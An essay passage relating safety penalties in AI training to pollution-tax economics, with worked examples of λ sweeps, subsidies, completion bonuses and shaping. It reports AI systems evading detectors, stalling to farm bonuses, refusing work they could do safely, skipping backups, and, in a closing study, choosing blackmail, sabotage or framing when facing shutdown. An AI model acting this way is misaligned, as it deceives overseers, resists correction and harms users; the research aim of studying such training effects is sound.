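Suppose the system starts by using the shortcut on half of its attempts. With β = 0.1, it uses the shortcut on 73% of attempts at λ = 0.1, 27% at λ = 0.3 and 10% at λ = 0.42, so a fixed penalty can hold the rate anywhere between 10% and 73%. With β = 0.01, the rate drops almost discontinuously, from 73% at λ = 0.19 to 27% at λ = 0.21.

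The experiments on language models described earlier suggest that fixed penalties can produce intermediate results. In Li and Shi's training on real computer tasks, the penalty sharply reduced violations but did not end them, although longer training might have reduced them further. Beigi and colleagues got almost the same results from a fixed penalty as from a limit, which would be unlikely if the limit had produced a result that no fixed penalty could. Neither experiment was designed to look for a jump.

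Ramirez and colleagues trained two small models with fixed penalties. In the network that had to set half its parameters to zero, the share left in use fell gradually from 85% to 25% as the penalty rose from 0.001 to 1, and a penalty of 0.22 left 50.5% in use. The classifier with the 70% target changed much more abruptly.

| Penalty rate | Average probability of the class |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50.2% |
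| 0.46 | 51.1% |
| 1.0 | 54.2% |
| 2.15 | 75.0% |
| 4.6 | 88.9% |
| 10 | 95.0% |

The probability rises by 21 percentage points between the neighbouring penalties 1 and 2.15, passing the target. This could be a jump or a steep slope, and it would take a finer search between those values to distinguish the two. With Lagrangian updates, λ settled at 1.83, so that is the first value to try.

### Sweeping λ to look for a jump

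A developer can test for a jump by training with a range of fixed penalties, known as a sweep:

1. Choose values of λ that each differ from the last by a constant factor, from one that leaves the unsafe behaviour in place to one that nearly eliminates it.
2. Train from the same starting model at each value, and record both task reward and unsafe behaviour.
3. Find the largest change between neighbouring values, and train again at a value between them.
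4. Repeat step 3 until the two values are close together.

Suppose the system acts unsafely in 90% of attempts when the penalty λ is 0.1 and in 5% when λ is 0.4. Testing the geometric mean of the two values, then repeating this on whichever half contains the drop, leaves two values that differ by about 9% after four rounds. If the unsafe rate is still roughly 90% at one and roughly 5% at the other, no fixed penalty is likely to hold the system at a rate in between. If intermediate rates have appeared, the curve is only steep, and a carefully chosen λ can work.

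The developer should train several times at each value near the drop and look at each run separately. Five runs with unsafe rates of 2%, 1%, 95%, 3% and 97% average about 40%, although none of them is close to 40%. A split like this suggests a tie between two strategies. The developer should also repeat a few runs from a model that already behaves safely. If the same λ leaves one model safe and the other unsafe, the result depends on the starting point, and a search over λ alone will not show whether a fixed penalty can produce the wanted behaviour.

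If behaviour doesn't change across a sweep of λ, the training procedure may be rescaling the rewards so that λ cancels out, as GRPO can, or the system may never try the safe strategy. If measured violations fall suddenly, the system may only have learned to evade detection, so the developer should confirm the fall with a separate detector.

A sweep takes many training runs: testing six values of λ with three runs each takes 18. A developer can start with a smaller model or shorter runs, but the jump may then lie at a different λ, or appear only in the full-sized model. It is therefore sensible to check the result with a few full-sized runs on either side of the suspected jump.

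If the jump is real and the behaviour on its safe side is acceptable, the developer can set λ well above the jump and accept the lost task reward. If only an intermediate rate of unsafe behaviour is acceptable, a limit on that rate with damped updates to λ is the better choice. The developer should then measure unsafe behaviour in the exact version to be released, because that version can exceed the limit even when the average over training meets it.

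## When a higher penalty leaves the unsafe strategy in place

Setting λ well above a jump works only if the safe strategy remains the best choice at every higher penalty. Economists have found cases where a moderate pollution tax leads a firm to choose clean technology but a higher tax leads it back to the dirty one, which is called a reverse switch here.

### A tax that brings back the dirty technology

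*Environmental Taxes and the Choice of Green Technology* (Krass, Nedorezov and Ovchinnikov, 2010) analysed a firm without competitors. The government announces a tax on emissions, and the firm then chooses its technology, output and price. The clean technology has a fixed cost, such as buying and installing equipment, which is the same however much the firm produces.

Suppose that when the firm makes x units, each sells for 10 − x more than it costs to make. The dirty technology emits 1 unit of pollution per unit of output, so under a tax of t the firm earns x(10 − x − t). It does best by making (10 − t)/2 units, which gives a profit of (10 − t)²/4. The clean technology emits 0.5 per unit but has a fixed cost of F. With it, the firm would make (10 − 0.5t)/2 units, for a profit of (10 − 0.5t)²/4 − F. The table is for F = 8.

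| Tax | Profit if dirty | Profit if clean | Firm's choice | Output | Emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.25 | 10.06 | Dirty | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 6.25 | 6.06 | Dirty | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 2.25 | 2.56 | Clean | 3.25 | 1.625 |
| 9 | 0.25 | −0.44 | Dirty | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The firm chooses the clean technology at taxes between 5.33 and 8, returns to the dirty one between 8 and 10, and closes above 10. A tax raises the firm's costs, so it charges more and sells less. At a tax of 9, the firm would sell only 2.75 units with the clean technology and earn 7.56 from them, which doesn't cover that technology's fixed cost of 8. It does better by making half a unit with the dirty technology and paying the tax.

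Emissions are still lower at a tax of 9 than at 7, because output has collapsed. The higher tax is therefore better for someone who cares only about total pollution, but not for someone who wants the industry to keep producing with clean equipment.

The reverse switch occurs only when F is between 6.25 and 8.33. If F is 6.25 or less, the firm stays clean until it closes. If F is above 8.33, as with F = 9, no tax makes the firm choose the clean technology.

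The table also assumes that the firm chooses its technology after learning the tax. If a firm bought the equipment at a tax of 7 and the tax then rose to 9, it would keep using the equipment, because it could not recover the 8 it had spent. It would earn 7.56 with the equipment and 0.25 without it. The firm would return to the dirty technology only when the equipment wore out, or if it had to pay the fixed cost again every year.

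### Why the incentive rises and then falls

When a tax rises slightly, a firm's profit falls by the increase times the firm's emissions. A higher tax therefore increases the clean technology's advantage only while a clean firm would emit less in total than a dirty one. A clean firm emits less per unit of output, but it also produces more because it pays less tax on each unit. In the example, the clean technology's advantage is greatest at a tax of 6.67, where both kinds of firm would emit 1.67 units. Above that, a clean firm would emit more. At a tax of 7, it would emit 1.625 units, compared with 1.5 for a dirty firm.

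Economists often express this through marginal abatement cost. A firm that has halved its emissions per unit of output must give up two units of output, instead of one, to cut emissions by one more unit. Further cuts therefore cost a clean firm more than a dirty firm once emissions are low. *Does more stringent environmental regulation induce or reduce technology adoption?* (Perino and Requate, 2012) showed that adoption first rises and then falls as regulation tightens whenever the two technologies' marginal abatement cost curves cross. The curves always cross if emissions are proportional to output and the new technology lowers emissions per unit of output.

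The effect of a higher tax therefore depends on the kind of technology. Calel (2011), in *Market-based instruments and technology choices*, combined the earlier theories in one model and distinguished two main cases. An end-of-pipe technology, such as a sulphur scrubber, cleans the exhaust without changing production, and the incentive to adopt it keeps rising with the price of emissions. This is why the firm in the earlier example bought the scrubber at every tax above 4, even though it also had a fixed cost of 8. An efficiency-enhancing technology lowers the emissions from each unit of input, and the incentive to adopt it peaks and then declines as the price rises. Calel noted that the classic argument for pollution pricing was about scrubbers, and that few end-of-pipe technologies for carbon were close to market, with carbon capture the possible exception.

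Firms in these examples choose between two technologies. *Is Emission Intensity or Output U-shaped in the Strictness of Environmental Policy?* (Dijkstra and Gil-Moltó, 2014) instead lets firms choose how clean to be on a continuous scale. With end-of-pipe technology, a higher tax always lowers both output and emissions per unit. With technology built into the production process, a very high tax has one of two effects. Either output shrinks towards zero, so firms stop spending on cleaner production and emissions per unit return to their original level, or production becomes so clean that the tax hardly affects it and output recovers. In both cases, total emissions fall as the tax rises.

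### More firms and more technologies

When many firms compete, only some of them make the reverse switch at a time. Bréchet and Meunier (2012), in *Are clean technology and environmental quality conflicting policy goals?*, modelled many identical firms selling in the same market. Each firm that adopts the clean technology produces more, which lowers the market price and makes adoption less attractive to the others. The firms therefore split between the two technologies, and as the tax increases, the share of clean firms first rises and then falls.

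In Bréchet and Meunier's model, suppose the market price is 10 minus total output, making y units costs a firm y²/2, and the clean technology emits 0.6 per unit and has a fixed cost of 6.25. No firm then adopts the clean technology at a tax below about 4.2. The share of firms that adopt it peaks at half when the tax is 6.25 and falls to 40% at a tax of 8. If the fixed cost is larger, the peak comes at a higher tax. Langinier, Martínez-Zarzoso and RayChaudhuri (2024), in *Environmental regulations and green innovation*, also predict an inverted U, but for innovation.

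Bréchet and Meunier add that, at a given high tax, total pollution can be greater when some firms are clean than when none are, because clean firms produce so much more. They compare this with the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons's observation that using coal more efficiently can increase total coal consumption.

With a third technology, there may also be no tax that leads the firm to choose the cleanest. In an example from Krass and colleagues, the cleanest technology is more profitable than the dirty one only at taxes between 0.884 and 1.790, and more profitable than a middle technology only above 1.986. These ranges don't overlap, so one of the other two is more profitable at every tax. A regulator who compared the technologies in pairs would wrongly conclude that a suitable tax existed.

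It is unclear how common the reverse switch is in practice. Krass and colleagues found it in about 27% of cases when they varied customers' sensitivity to price and the cost and cleanliness of the clean technology. This figure depends on the ranges they chose, so it isn't an estimate for real firms, but it does show that the effect doesn't require carefully chosen values. Krass and colleagues also warn that a regulator seldom knows the critical taxes exactly and could accidentally push a firm past the upper one.

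A regulator may even choose a tax so high that the firm abandons the clean technology. In the main example from Krass and colleagues, the firm picks the clean technology at taxes between 0.616 and 1.828. The best tax for society lies in this range when each unit of pollution does moderate harm, but it is 2.244 when the harm per unit exceeds 5.2, and the firm then uses the dirty technology. The regulator would prefer clean technology at this high tax, but the firm won't choose it, so a very small output from the dirty technology becomes the better option.

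In that example, society would still be better off with clean technology, which it could have if the government also paid the fixed cost. In Perino and Requate's model, however, even the best outcome for society has less clean technology when harm rises steeply enough, so the decline in adoption is not a failure of regulation. If an activity is harmful enough, it may be best to do very little of it, and equipment with a high fixed cost is then not worth buying.

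### When the effect disappears

A reverse switch needs several things at once, and removing any one of the following is enough to prevent it in these models:

- **A difference in fixed costs.** Krass and colleagues prove that if all technologies have the same fixed cost, a firm that chooses the cleanest at one tax also chooses it at any higher tax at which it stays open. The proof works for any demand that falls as the price rises. A subsidy that covers the difference has the same effect.
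- **A clean technology that still pays a lot of tax.** If the clean technology in the first example emitted nothing, the firm would adopt it at a tax of 1.75 and keep it at every higher tax. An emission rate of 0.43 or less would be enough to prevent the reverse switch when F = 8.
- **Output that falls with the tax.** In Amacher and Malik's model, firms compare the costs of controlling pollution and do not lose customers, so a higher tax never brings back the dirty technology.
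- **A technology that changes emissions per unit.** End-of-pipe equipment doesn't make a clean firm expand its output, so its advantage keeps growing with the tax.

### Taxes fixed before the technology arrives

A tax can leave firms with an inferior technology if the government sets it too early, even without a reverse switch. *Technological Lock-in Due to Environmental Taxation* (Chiroleu-Assouline and Koch, 2026) models a government that commits to one tax for two periods while cleaner technologies arrive over time. The technologies differ only in their emission rate and their fixed cost of adoption, and nobody is certain that the cleanest will appear.

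If the government underestimates the chance that the cleanest technology will arrive, it sets the tax too low, and the firm waits and keeps its first technology. If it overestimates that chance, it sets the tax so high that the firm adopts nothing. A larger error matters in a wider range of cases. Competition between identical firms raises the tax needed for adoption, but if one firm can adopt more cheaply than its rival, adoption becomes easier for both.

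Fixed costs can also delay adoption instead of preventing it. *Imperfect Competition and the Adoption of Clean Technology* (Hoarau and Ponssard, 2025) models cement producers that can install carbon capture while the cost of emitting carbon rises steadily. With five competitors and no further government support, the industry in the model adopts carbon capture in 2042, later than would be best for society. The rising cost eventually leads firms to adopt the clean technology, but competition between a few large firms delays it.

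### What experiments and company data add

The reverse switch is so far mainly a theoretical result. In *Technology Adoption under Emissions Taxes and Permit Markets with Price Collars*, Cason, de Vries and Stranlund (2024) tested the more familiar prediction that firms adopt more clean technology when the price of pollution is higher. In their laboratory experiment, 232 people acted as firms in 29 markets. Each market had about eight firms with different costs and ran for 20 periods. In every period, a firm could pay a fixed cost for a technology that made abatement cheaper, and then bid for pollution permits.

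The markets differed in how far the permit price could move. One group had no price controls, while others had a minimum and a maximum price, known as a price collar. In two groups the minimum and maximum were equal, which is the same as a tax, set high in one group and low in the other. The results, published in 2026, closely matched the theory. More firms adopted the technology when the expected price of pollution was higher, and firms with higher abatement costs adopted it more often.

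This is good evidence that people respond to pollution prices as the theory predicts, but it is not evidence against a reverse switch. The technology in the experiment lowered the cost of every unit of abatement, so the two cost curves never crossed. This resembles Calel's end-of-pipe case, where theory predicts no reverse switch. Testing for a reverse switch would require a technology that lowers emissions per unit of output, firms that can also reduce their output, and a tax high enough to give them a reason to do so.

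Research by Martin Jacob and Kira Zerwer, described in IESE Insight, offers some support for one part of the mechanism. They found that companies invested less after an emissions tax was introduced, and that the fall was largest among companies that couldn't pass the tax on to customers or suppliers. The result concerns investment in general, so it does not show that companies gave up clean technology.

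### What a very high λ can and cannot do

An AI system that declines tasks or does only part of them is like a firm that cuts its output in response to a pollution tax. As with the tax, raising λ cannot increase the average number of measured unsafe acts if training finds the policy with the highest average R − λv. This result requires no further assumptions about technology.

To see why, suppose policy A is best at λ₁ and policy B is best at a higher rate, λ₂. Then

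R_A − λ₁v_A ≥ R_B − λ₁v_B

R_B − λ₂v_B ≥ R_A − λ₂v_A

Adding the two lines gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(v_A − v_B) ≥ 0, so v_B is no larger than v_A. For the same reason, the firm's emissions fell even when it went back to the dirty technology.

However, the result concerns total unsafe acts, not unsafe acts per piece of work. A higher λ could still lead a system to do much less work but do it more dangerously. This would be the closest counterpart of the reverse switch, and it can happen if acting safely has a fixed cost within each attempt.

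Suppose a coding system can make one essential change to a user's files, worth 1 in reward, and four optional changes, worth 0.3 each. Each change made without a backup counts as one unsafe act. A backup protects some of the files, so each change then counts as 0.4 of an unsafe act on average. Making the backup takes many commands, which lowers the reward by 0.7 in total.

| λ | Best score without a backup | Best score with a backup | Highest-scoring behaviour | Unsafe acts | Unsafe acts per change |
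|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 1.3 | Five changes, no backup | 5 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | Five changes with a backup | 2 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | One change, no backup | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | −0.1 | −0.14 | No changes, for a score of 0 | 0 | none made |

The backup is worth making for λ between 0.23 and 0.5. Above 0.5, the system scores best by skipping the optional changes and making the essential one without a backup. A developer who looked only at total unsafe acts would see progress from 5 to 2 to 1, even though the system had stopped making backups.

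This example is inferred from the economics, not from an observed case. It also needs the same conditions as the firm's reverse switch. If the backup protected every file, the system would make one at every λ above 0.14. If the reward included no deduction for the backup's commands, the system would make one whenever it made any changes. Developers who deduct a small amount of reward per command to encourage efficiency should therefore check whether the deduction falls mainly on safety measures. A detector's false alarms also matter, because they apply some of the penalty to a safe strategy, just as the clean firm still pays some tax.

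### Exploration as a fixed cost

A more common obstacle in training is that the system has not yet learned to work safely. It has to try a careful approach many times, and fail often, before it succeeds. Like the fixed cost of clean technology, this search has to happen once before the system benefits.

The resemblance is only partial. A firm comparing technologies subtracts the cost of new equipment from its profit, but training does not subtract failed attempts from the score of the strategy it eventually produces. Those attempts use the developer's computing time, but once the system has learned the careful approach, only that approach's current score counts. A higher λ therefore does not push such a system back to the unsafe approach, much as a firm that already owns clean equipment keeps using it.

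A theorem by Nangue Tasse and colleagues supports this conclusion. It holds for every penalty above a minimum they derived, so the tasks they considered have no upper threshold like the tax of 8 in the first example.

The time needed to learn does increase, as their experiment with the pool of lava showed. A developer with a limited training budget may therefore stop training before a penalty that would eventually produce safe behaviour has done so.

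The theorem also assumes that a policy which might never finish the task has an unboundedly bad score, so a learner can't do well by doing nothing. In many language-model tasks, however, the system can easily avoid acting by declining the task or reporting that it cannot complete it. Li and Shi's models did the equivalent when training used only the penalty.

### When the careful approach never gets started

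In the running example, the careful approach succeeds 7 times in 10 and the shortcut 9 times in 10. Suppose the system is new to the careful approach and at first succeeds at it only once in 10 attempts, although practice would raise this to 7. Suppose also that the detector flags some of these early careful attempts, because of the system's mistakes or false alarms. The system can always do nothing and score 0. The table shows which behaviour has the highest average score at the start of training.

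| Early careful attempts flagged | Shortcut scores highest | Careful approach scores highest | Doing nothing scores highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | λ below 0.8 | λ above 0.8 | Never |
| 5% | λ below 0.84 | λ from 0.84 to 2 | λ above 2 |
| 15% | λ below 0.9 | Never | λ above 0.9 |

The second row looks like the firm with F = 8, because the careful approach leads only within a range of penalties. The third looks like the firm with F = 9, because the careful approach never leads. But at a high penalty the firm goes back to its dirty technology, while the learner stops working, which is closer to a firm closing down than to a reverse switch.

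Once the system has practised, if the careful approach succeeds 7 times in 10 and the detector flags only 1% of careful attempts, that approach scores highest for any λ between about 0.2 and 70. In the third row, the shortcut can therefore persist under penalties of up to 0.9, although a penalty of 0.25 would be enough to displace it if the system already knew the careful approach. A firm could look ahead and invest in equipment that would pay off later. Ordinary training responds to the scores of the system's current attempts, so it can be worse than a firm at adopting an approach that scores well only after practice.

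These figures show the pressure at the start of training, and the outcome may differ. Group training also reinforces the occasional careful attempt that succeeds, so the careful approach may improve even while the system rarely uses it. That approach will succeed more often on some tasks than on others, and what the system learns on the easier tasks may carry over to the harder ones. A large language model may also know how to make a backup or ask for permission before any penalty is introduced, in which case it has little to search for.

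The greatest difficulty is with strategies the system rarely tries, like the price wars in Tran and Yu's experiment. If a system never makes a careful attempt, training can compare the shortcut only with failure, refusal and other unsafe attempts. Raising λ can then make the shortcut less common, but it cannot teach the system the careful approach.

Thomas and colleagues and Nangue Tasse and colleagues found slower learning under large penalties, and Li and Shi's models were inactive. These results fit this account better than they fit a literal reverse switch. None of these experiments showed a higher penalty bringing back an abandoned unsafe strategy, but none was designed to look for this. It is not yet known how often heavy penalties make language models refuse work they could have learned to do safely.

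### Inaction and lock-in

A system that has learned to refuse a task has not learned to do it safely. A system that refuses everything commits no unsafe acts, so a developer may find this failure acceptable. For a task that is dangerous in itself, refusal may even be the right result, as with Perino and Requate's argument that a very harmful activity may be best kept small. But if later training or a user's instructions push the system to act, the unsafe shortcut may still be the only method it has learned. Similarly, a dirty factory that closed because of a tax would reopen with its old equipment if the government repealed the tax. This is again an inference, but it is a reason to ask what a system does when it can no longer refuse.

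The mistakes in Chiroleu-Assouline and Koch's model also have counterparts in AI training. A developer who fixes λ before training has to guess how well the system will learn the careful approach. Suppose the detector flags 5% of early careful attempts, as in the second row of the table. A developer who doubts that the system can learn the approach might choose λ = 0.5 to preserve task success, and the shortcut would remain. A developer who expects the system to learn it easily might choose λ = 5, and the system would first learn to do nothing.

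Adjusting λ during training could avoid both mistakes here. The developer could start at λ = 1, where the careful approach scores 0.05, doing nothing scores 0 and the shortcut scores −0.1. Once practice has made the careful approach reliable, the developer could raise λ to 10, and the careful approach would still score 0.6. If training had started at λ = 10, the careful approach would have averaged −0.4.

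The margin at the start is small, and with 15% of early careful attempts flagged, no starting value of λ works. Better detection would help if most of the flags were false alarms. If they were real mistakes by an inexperienced system, the developer would need something other than the penalty to make the careful approach worth practising.

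## Adding a reward for the safe strategy

When a penalty cannot make the careful approach worth practising, a developer can try rewarding that approach directly. Governments can similarly pay a firm for each unit of pollution it avoids or contribute to the cost of clean equipment, though these two payments have very different effects.

### Payments for avoided pollution

In the smoke example, the firm emits 10 units, each unit does damage of 6, and abating *a* units costs *a*²/2. Suppose the government pays the firm 6 for each unit it abates, instead of charging 6 for each unit it emits. The firm's net bill is then

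a²/2 − 6a

Under the tax, the firm's total cost is a²/2 + 6(10 − a), which equals its net cost under the subsidy, a²/2 − 6a, plus 60. The 60 does not depend on *a*, so the firm abates 6 units either way. With the subsidy, it spends 18 on abatement and receives 36, so it ends up 18 better off. With the tax, it spends the same 18 on abatement and pays 24 in tax, a total of 42.

This difference affects whether the firm stays in business. Suppose the firm would make a profit of 20 if it could pollute freely. Its abatement and remaining smoke cost society 42, so society would be better off if the firm closed. Under the tax it closes, because it would otherwise lose 22. Under the subsidy it earns 38 and stays open, and that profit attracts new firms. If two more open, the three firms together emit 12 units, more than the single firm emitted before the subsidy.

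In the long run, subsidies for cutting pollution draw too many firms into the industry, and total emissions can be higher than with no subsidy. The economist Robert Kohn describes this result as well known, and the textbook by Baumol and Oates gives the same warning. A subsidy also requires the government to estimate what each firm would have emitted without it, so a firm that expects to be paid has a reason to pollute more beforehand. Economists still consider subsidies, partly because polluters accept them more readily than taxes.

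### Payments towards clean equipment

A payment towards the fixed cost of clean technology changes which technology the firm chooses. In the earlier example of a reverse switch, the clean technology had a fixed cost of 8, and the firm returned to the dirty technology at taxes above 8. Suppose the government contributes 3, so the firm pays 5.

| Tax | Profit if dirty | Profit if clean, fixed cost 8 | Profit if clean, fixed cost 5 |
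|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.25 | 10.06 | 13.06 |
| 5 | 6.25 | 6.06 | 9.06 |
| 7 | 2.25 | 2.56 | 5.56 |
| 9 | 0.25 | −0.44 | 2.56 |

The firm now adopts the clean technology at a tax of 2.45 instead of 5.33, and keeps it until it closes at a tax of about 11. The reverse switch has disappeared. A contribution of 1.75 would have been enough to remove it.

The payment can raise emissions. At a tax of 9, the subsidised firm emits 1.375 units and the dirty firm would emit 0.5, because the subsidised firm produces more than five times as much. If each unit of pollution does damage of 9, society is still better off by about 3 after subtracting the equipment's full cost of 8.

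A payment for equipment is also easier to administer, as *Converting Technology to Mitigate Environmental Damage* (Levi and Nault, 2004) explains. In its model, the regulator can see how much a firm produces and whether it has converted to cleaner technology, but not the condition of its plant or the damage it does. Under reasonable conditions, paying every converting firm the same lump sum is better than basing the payment on output. One Canadian programme, for example, paid owners of commercial vehicles $1,000 for each vehicle they converted to natural gas or propane. The weakness is that firms with well-kept plants convert, while firms with the worst plants, which do more damage per unit produced, find conversion too expensive.

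### Bonuses that reward stalling

In reinforcement learning, a bonus for each safe step resembles a payment for each unit of avoided pollution. Suppose every attempt lasts 100 steps. An attempt with 3 unsafe steps loses 3 under a penalty of 1 per unsafe step, and gains 97 under a bonus of 1 per safe step. The two totals differ by 100 for every attempt, so both schemes rank attempts in the same order. Group training subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, which removes the 100.

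The schemes are no longer equivalent if the system can choose when to stop. Suppose a task is worth 5 and takes 10 safe steps, and an attempt may last up to 50 steps.

| Behaviour | Score with the penalty | Score with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Finishes in 10 steps | 5 | 15 |
| Adds 40 harmless steps, then finishes | 5 | 55 |
| Takes 50 harmless steps and never finishes | 0 | 50 |
| Stops at once | 0 | 0 |

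With the bonus, a coding system could earn 40 extra points by listing the same folder 40 times. Even an attempt that never finishes the task scores far more than one that finishes promptly.

A penalty can cause the opposite problem and end useful work early, because false alarms can make a model score higher by stopping at once than by finishing. A bonus can prolong useless work, much as a subsidy keeps open firms that a tax would close.

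### Bonuses for finishing safely

A developer can remove the incentive to stall by giving a single bonus B when the system finishes a task and the detector has flagged nothing. In the running example, the careful approach succeeds 7 times in 10 and the shortcut 9 times in 10. If the detector catches every shortcut, the average reward is 0.7(1 + B) for the careful approach and 0.9 for the shortcut, so a bonus above 0.29 makes the careful approach more rewarding.

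Doing nothing earns neither the task reward nor the bonus, so a large B does not favour inaction, as a large λ can. A bonus could therefore help the inexperienced system, whose careful attempts succeeded only 10% of the time and were flagged 15% of the time. No penalty made the careful approach score highest for that system, but a bonus above 9.4 would if flags are equally likely on successful and failed attempts.

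However, this bonus needs a much better detector than a penalty does, because every shortcut that the detector misses also collects the bonus. If the detector catches a share p of shortcuts, the shortcut averages

0.9(1 + (1 − p)B)

When p is below 22%, the shortcut collects the bonus more often than the careful approach, so no bonus is large enough to make the careful approach score higher. A penalty can still do so. At p = 0.2 with no false alarms, any λ above 1 is enough. For the inexperienced system, the detector would have to catch about 91% of shortcuts before any bonus could work.

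A completion bonus also gives a system no reason to stop when it can finish a task only by acting unsafely. The unsafe shortcut still averages at least 0.9 and stopping scores 0, so only a penalty can make stopping the better choice.

### Potential-based shaping

The potential-based bonuses mentioned earlier are a kind of reward shaping, which adds rewards to guide a learner towards a goal. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that these bonuses leave the best policy unchanged. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on their paper, Klassen (2016) introduces the idea with the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point for each step and earns 100 for reaching a goal.

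Suppose the designer adds 3 points for each step towards the goal. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the bicycle gains 1 point each time it goes forward and back, and can repeat this for ever. Similarly, in a 1998 experiment, researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles around its starting point.

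The remedy is to give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and to add the change in potential to the reward for every step:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. If the potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, a step forward still earns 2 points, but a step back now loses 4. Going forward and back loses 2 points in total, as it did before the designer added anything.

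By the theorem, the same policies are best with and without the added reward. In the simplest case, γ = 1, the potential of each intermediate state is added once and subtracted once, so the total added reward is the potential at the end minus the potential at the start. This total is the same for every route between those two points. The guarantee fails if a system can stop at different places and keep the potential it has accumulated, so all endings must have the same potential.

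Shaping still affects how quickly a system learns. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping has the same effect on learners that keep a table of estimated future rewards as adding the potential to their starting estimates. It can therefore speed learning up or, if the potential is badly chosen, slow it down. Klassen suggests using a rough estimate of the future reward available from each state as the potential.

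A safety penalty falls outside the theorem because it is meant to change which policy is best. Suppose a developer tried to write the penalty as a potential by assigning −1 to every state in which the system has overwritten a user's file. The system would lose 1 point when it overwrote the file. But if all endings have a potential of 0, it would get the point back at the end of the attempt, so the shortcut would again score higher than the careful approach.

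A developer can combine a penalty that makes the careful approach score highest with shaping that gives early credit for steps towards it, such as making a backup. Shaping helps only if training gives credit for individual steps. In group training that scores whole attempts, shaping with γ = 1 adds the same total to every attempt at a task, so it cancels when the group's average is subtracted.

### Why a tax alone is a costly way to redirect research

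Shaping helps a learner find a strategy without permanently changing the incentives. Economists have considered whether temporary support could do the same for clean technology. Daron Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion, Leonardo Bursztyn and David Hémous published the standard model in 2012. In this theory of "directed technical change", researchers choose to improve either clean or dirty technology, depending on which promises more profit. If dirty technology is ahead, it has the larger market and more knowledge to build on, so it attracts most of the research and moves further ahead.

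A simplified example shows why a tax alone is costly. Suppose a dirty process earns a firm 10 a year and a clean one earns 6. A year of research adds 1 to whichever process researchers study, and without a subsidy they study the one the firm uses. The government must tax the dirty process by more than 4 a year to make the firm switch. Research then moves to the clean process, but the firm earns 4 less than before in the first year, 3 less in the second, 2 less in the third and 1 less in the fourth, for a total loss of 10.

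The government could instead pay researchers to study the clean process while the firm goes on using the dirty one. After four years, both processes earn 10. After a fifth, the clean process earns 11, so the firm chooses it without a tax, researchers follow the firm, and the subsidy can end. This avoids the loss of 10, but the government has to pay the researchers, and the pollution continues until the firm switches. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore recommend both a carbon tax to limit the damage and a research subsidy to redirect innovation. They find that temporary support is enough if clean and dirty inputs are close substitutes, and that delay is costly because dirty technology keeps improving.

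*Optimal Mix of Policy Instruments and Green Technology Transitions* (Dato and Krysiak, 2021) examines which measure a government should use at each stage of the transition if it can use only one at a time. In the model, the government often begins with a tax on the old technology that limits damage without causing a switch. It then subsidises the new technology to bring it into the market, returns to a tax to keep the old one out, and may finish with another subsidy to spread the new technology further.

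### Evidence from cars and energy

The car industry provides evidence for two parts of this theory. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion et al., 2016) compares firms' patents for clean cars, such as electric and hybrid models, with their patents for combustion engines, across 80 countries and several decades. Firms that faced higher fuel prices, including tax, tended to patent more clean technology and less dirty technology. Firms also tended to continue with the kind of technology they had worked on before. A price on pollution can therefore redirect research, but it has to overcome that tendency. Patents measure invention, so the results do not show how quickly drivers or manufacturers switched to clean cars.

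In a review of the wider literature, Dechezleprêtre and Hémous also find ample evidence that innovation responds to fuel and energy prices. But progress can reverse when incentives or politics change. Dugoua and Moscona (2025), in *The Economics of Climate Innovation*, point to the large fall in American clean-technology innovation during the 2010s. It is therefore risky for a government to withdraw support before clean technology is competitive.

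Taxes also play a larger role in recent work than they did in the simplified example. People become better at using a technology by using it, which economists call learning by doing. *Meeting Climate Targets under Distortionary Fiscal Policy* (Dobkowitz, 2026) adds learning by doing to a model of directed technical change. In this model, a carbon tax moves production towards green technology, so workers gain experience with it, and this experience makes green research more attractive. The tax redirects research more effectively when green expertise is already high.

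When Dobkowitz fitted the model to the American economy, the best carbon tax stayed more than 2% above the social cost of carbon throughout the transition, because of the experience the tax builds up. In the model, governments have to pay for research subsidies with taxes that discourage work. This makes subsidies less attractive, so a carbon tax may replace some of them. A carbon tax also makes it harder to raise the public money that subsidies need.

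### Demonstrations of safe strategies

In training, practising the careful approach corresponds to doing clean research. A model that mostly takes the shortcut will mostly improve at that. A developer can break this pattern with demonstrations, which are worked examples of the careful approach that the model learns to imitate.

Suppose demonstrations raise the inexperienced system's success with the careful approach from 1 in 10 to 5 in 10, and reduce the share of careful attempts that the detector flags from 15% to 5%. Every λ between 0.42 and 10 now makes the careful approach score highest, whereas no λ did before. The demonstrations widen the range of penalties that work, as the contribution of 3 did for the firm. They do this by improving the system's ability, so they do not need to appear in the reward.

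The developer can stop giving demonstrations once the system has learned the careful approach, but usually has to keep the penalty. In the economic model, clean technology can overtake dirty technology and then needs no further support, but the careful approach may never earn as much task reward as the shortcut. If its reward levels off at 0.7 while the shortcut earns 0.9, training without a penalty will lead the system back to the shortcut.

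Demonstrations may also teach a strategy too narrowly, as the forced price wars did in Tran and Yu's experiment. Two large experiments from 2026 provide better evidence on what makes safe behaviour spread to new situations.

### Teaching a model the reasons for safe behaviour

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied how to stop Anthropic's Claude models from acting unethically in fictional dilemmas. In one test, a model that learns it is about to be shut down can blackmail the engineer responsible. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of examples and measured how often it chose to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The sizes in the table are in tokens, the words and parts of words that a model processes.

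| Training examples | Size | Average rate of unethical choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI declines the unethical option in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with answers that discuss the ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set with such answers | 85 million | 1% |
| An AI advises users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

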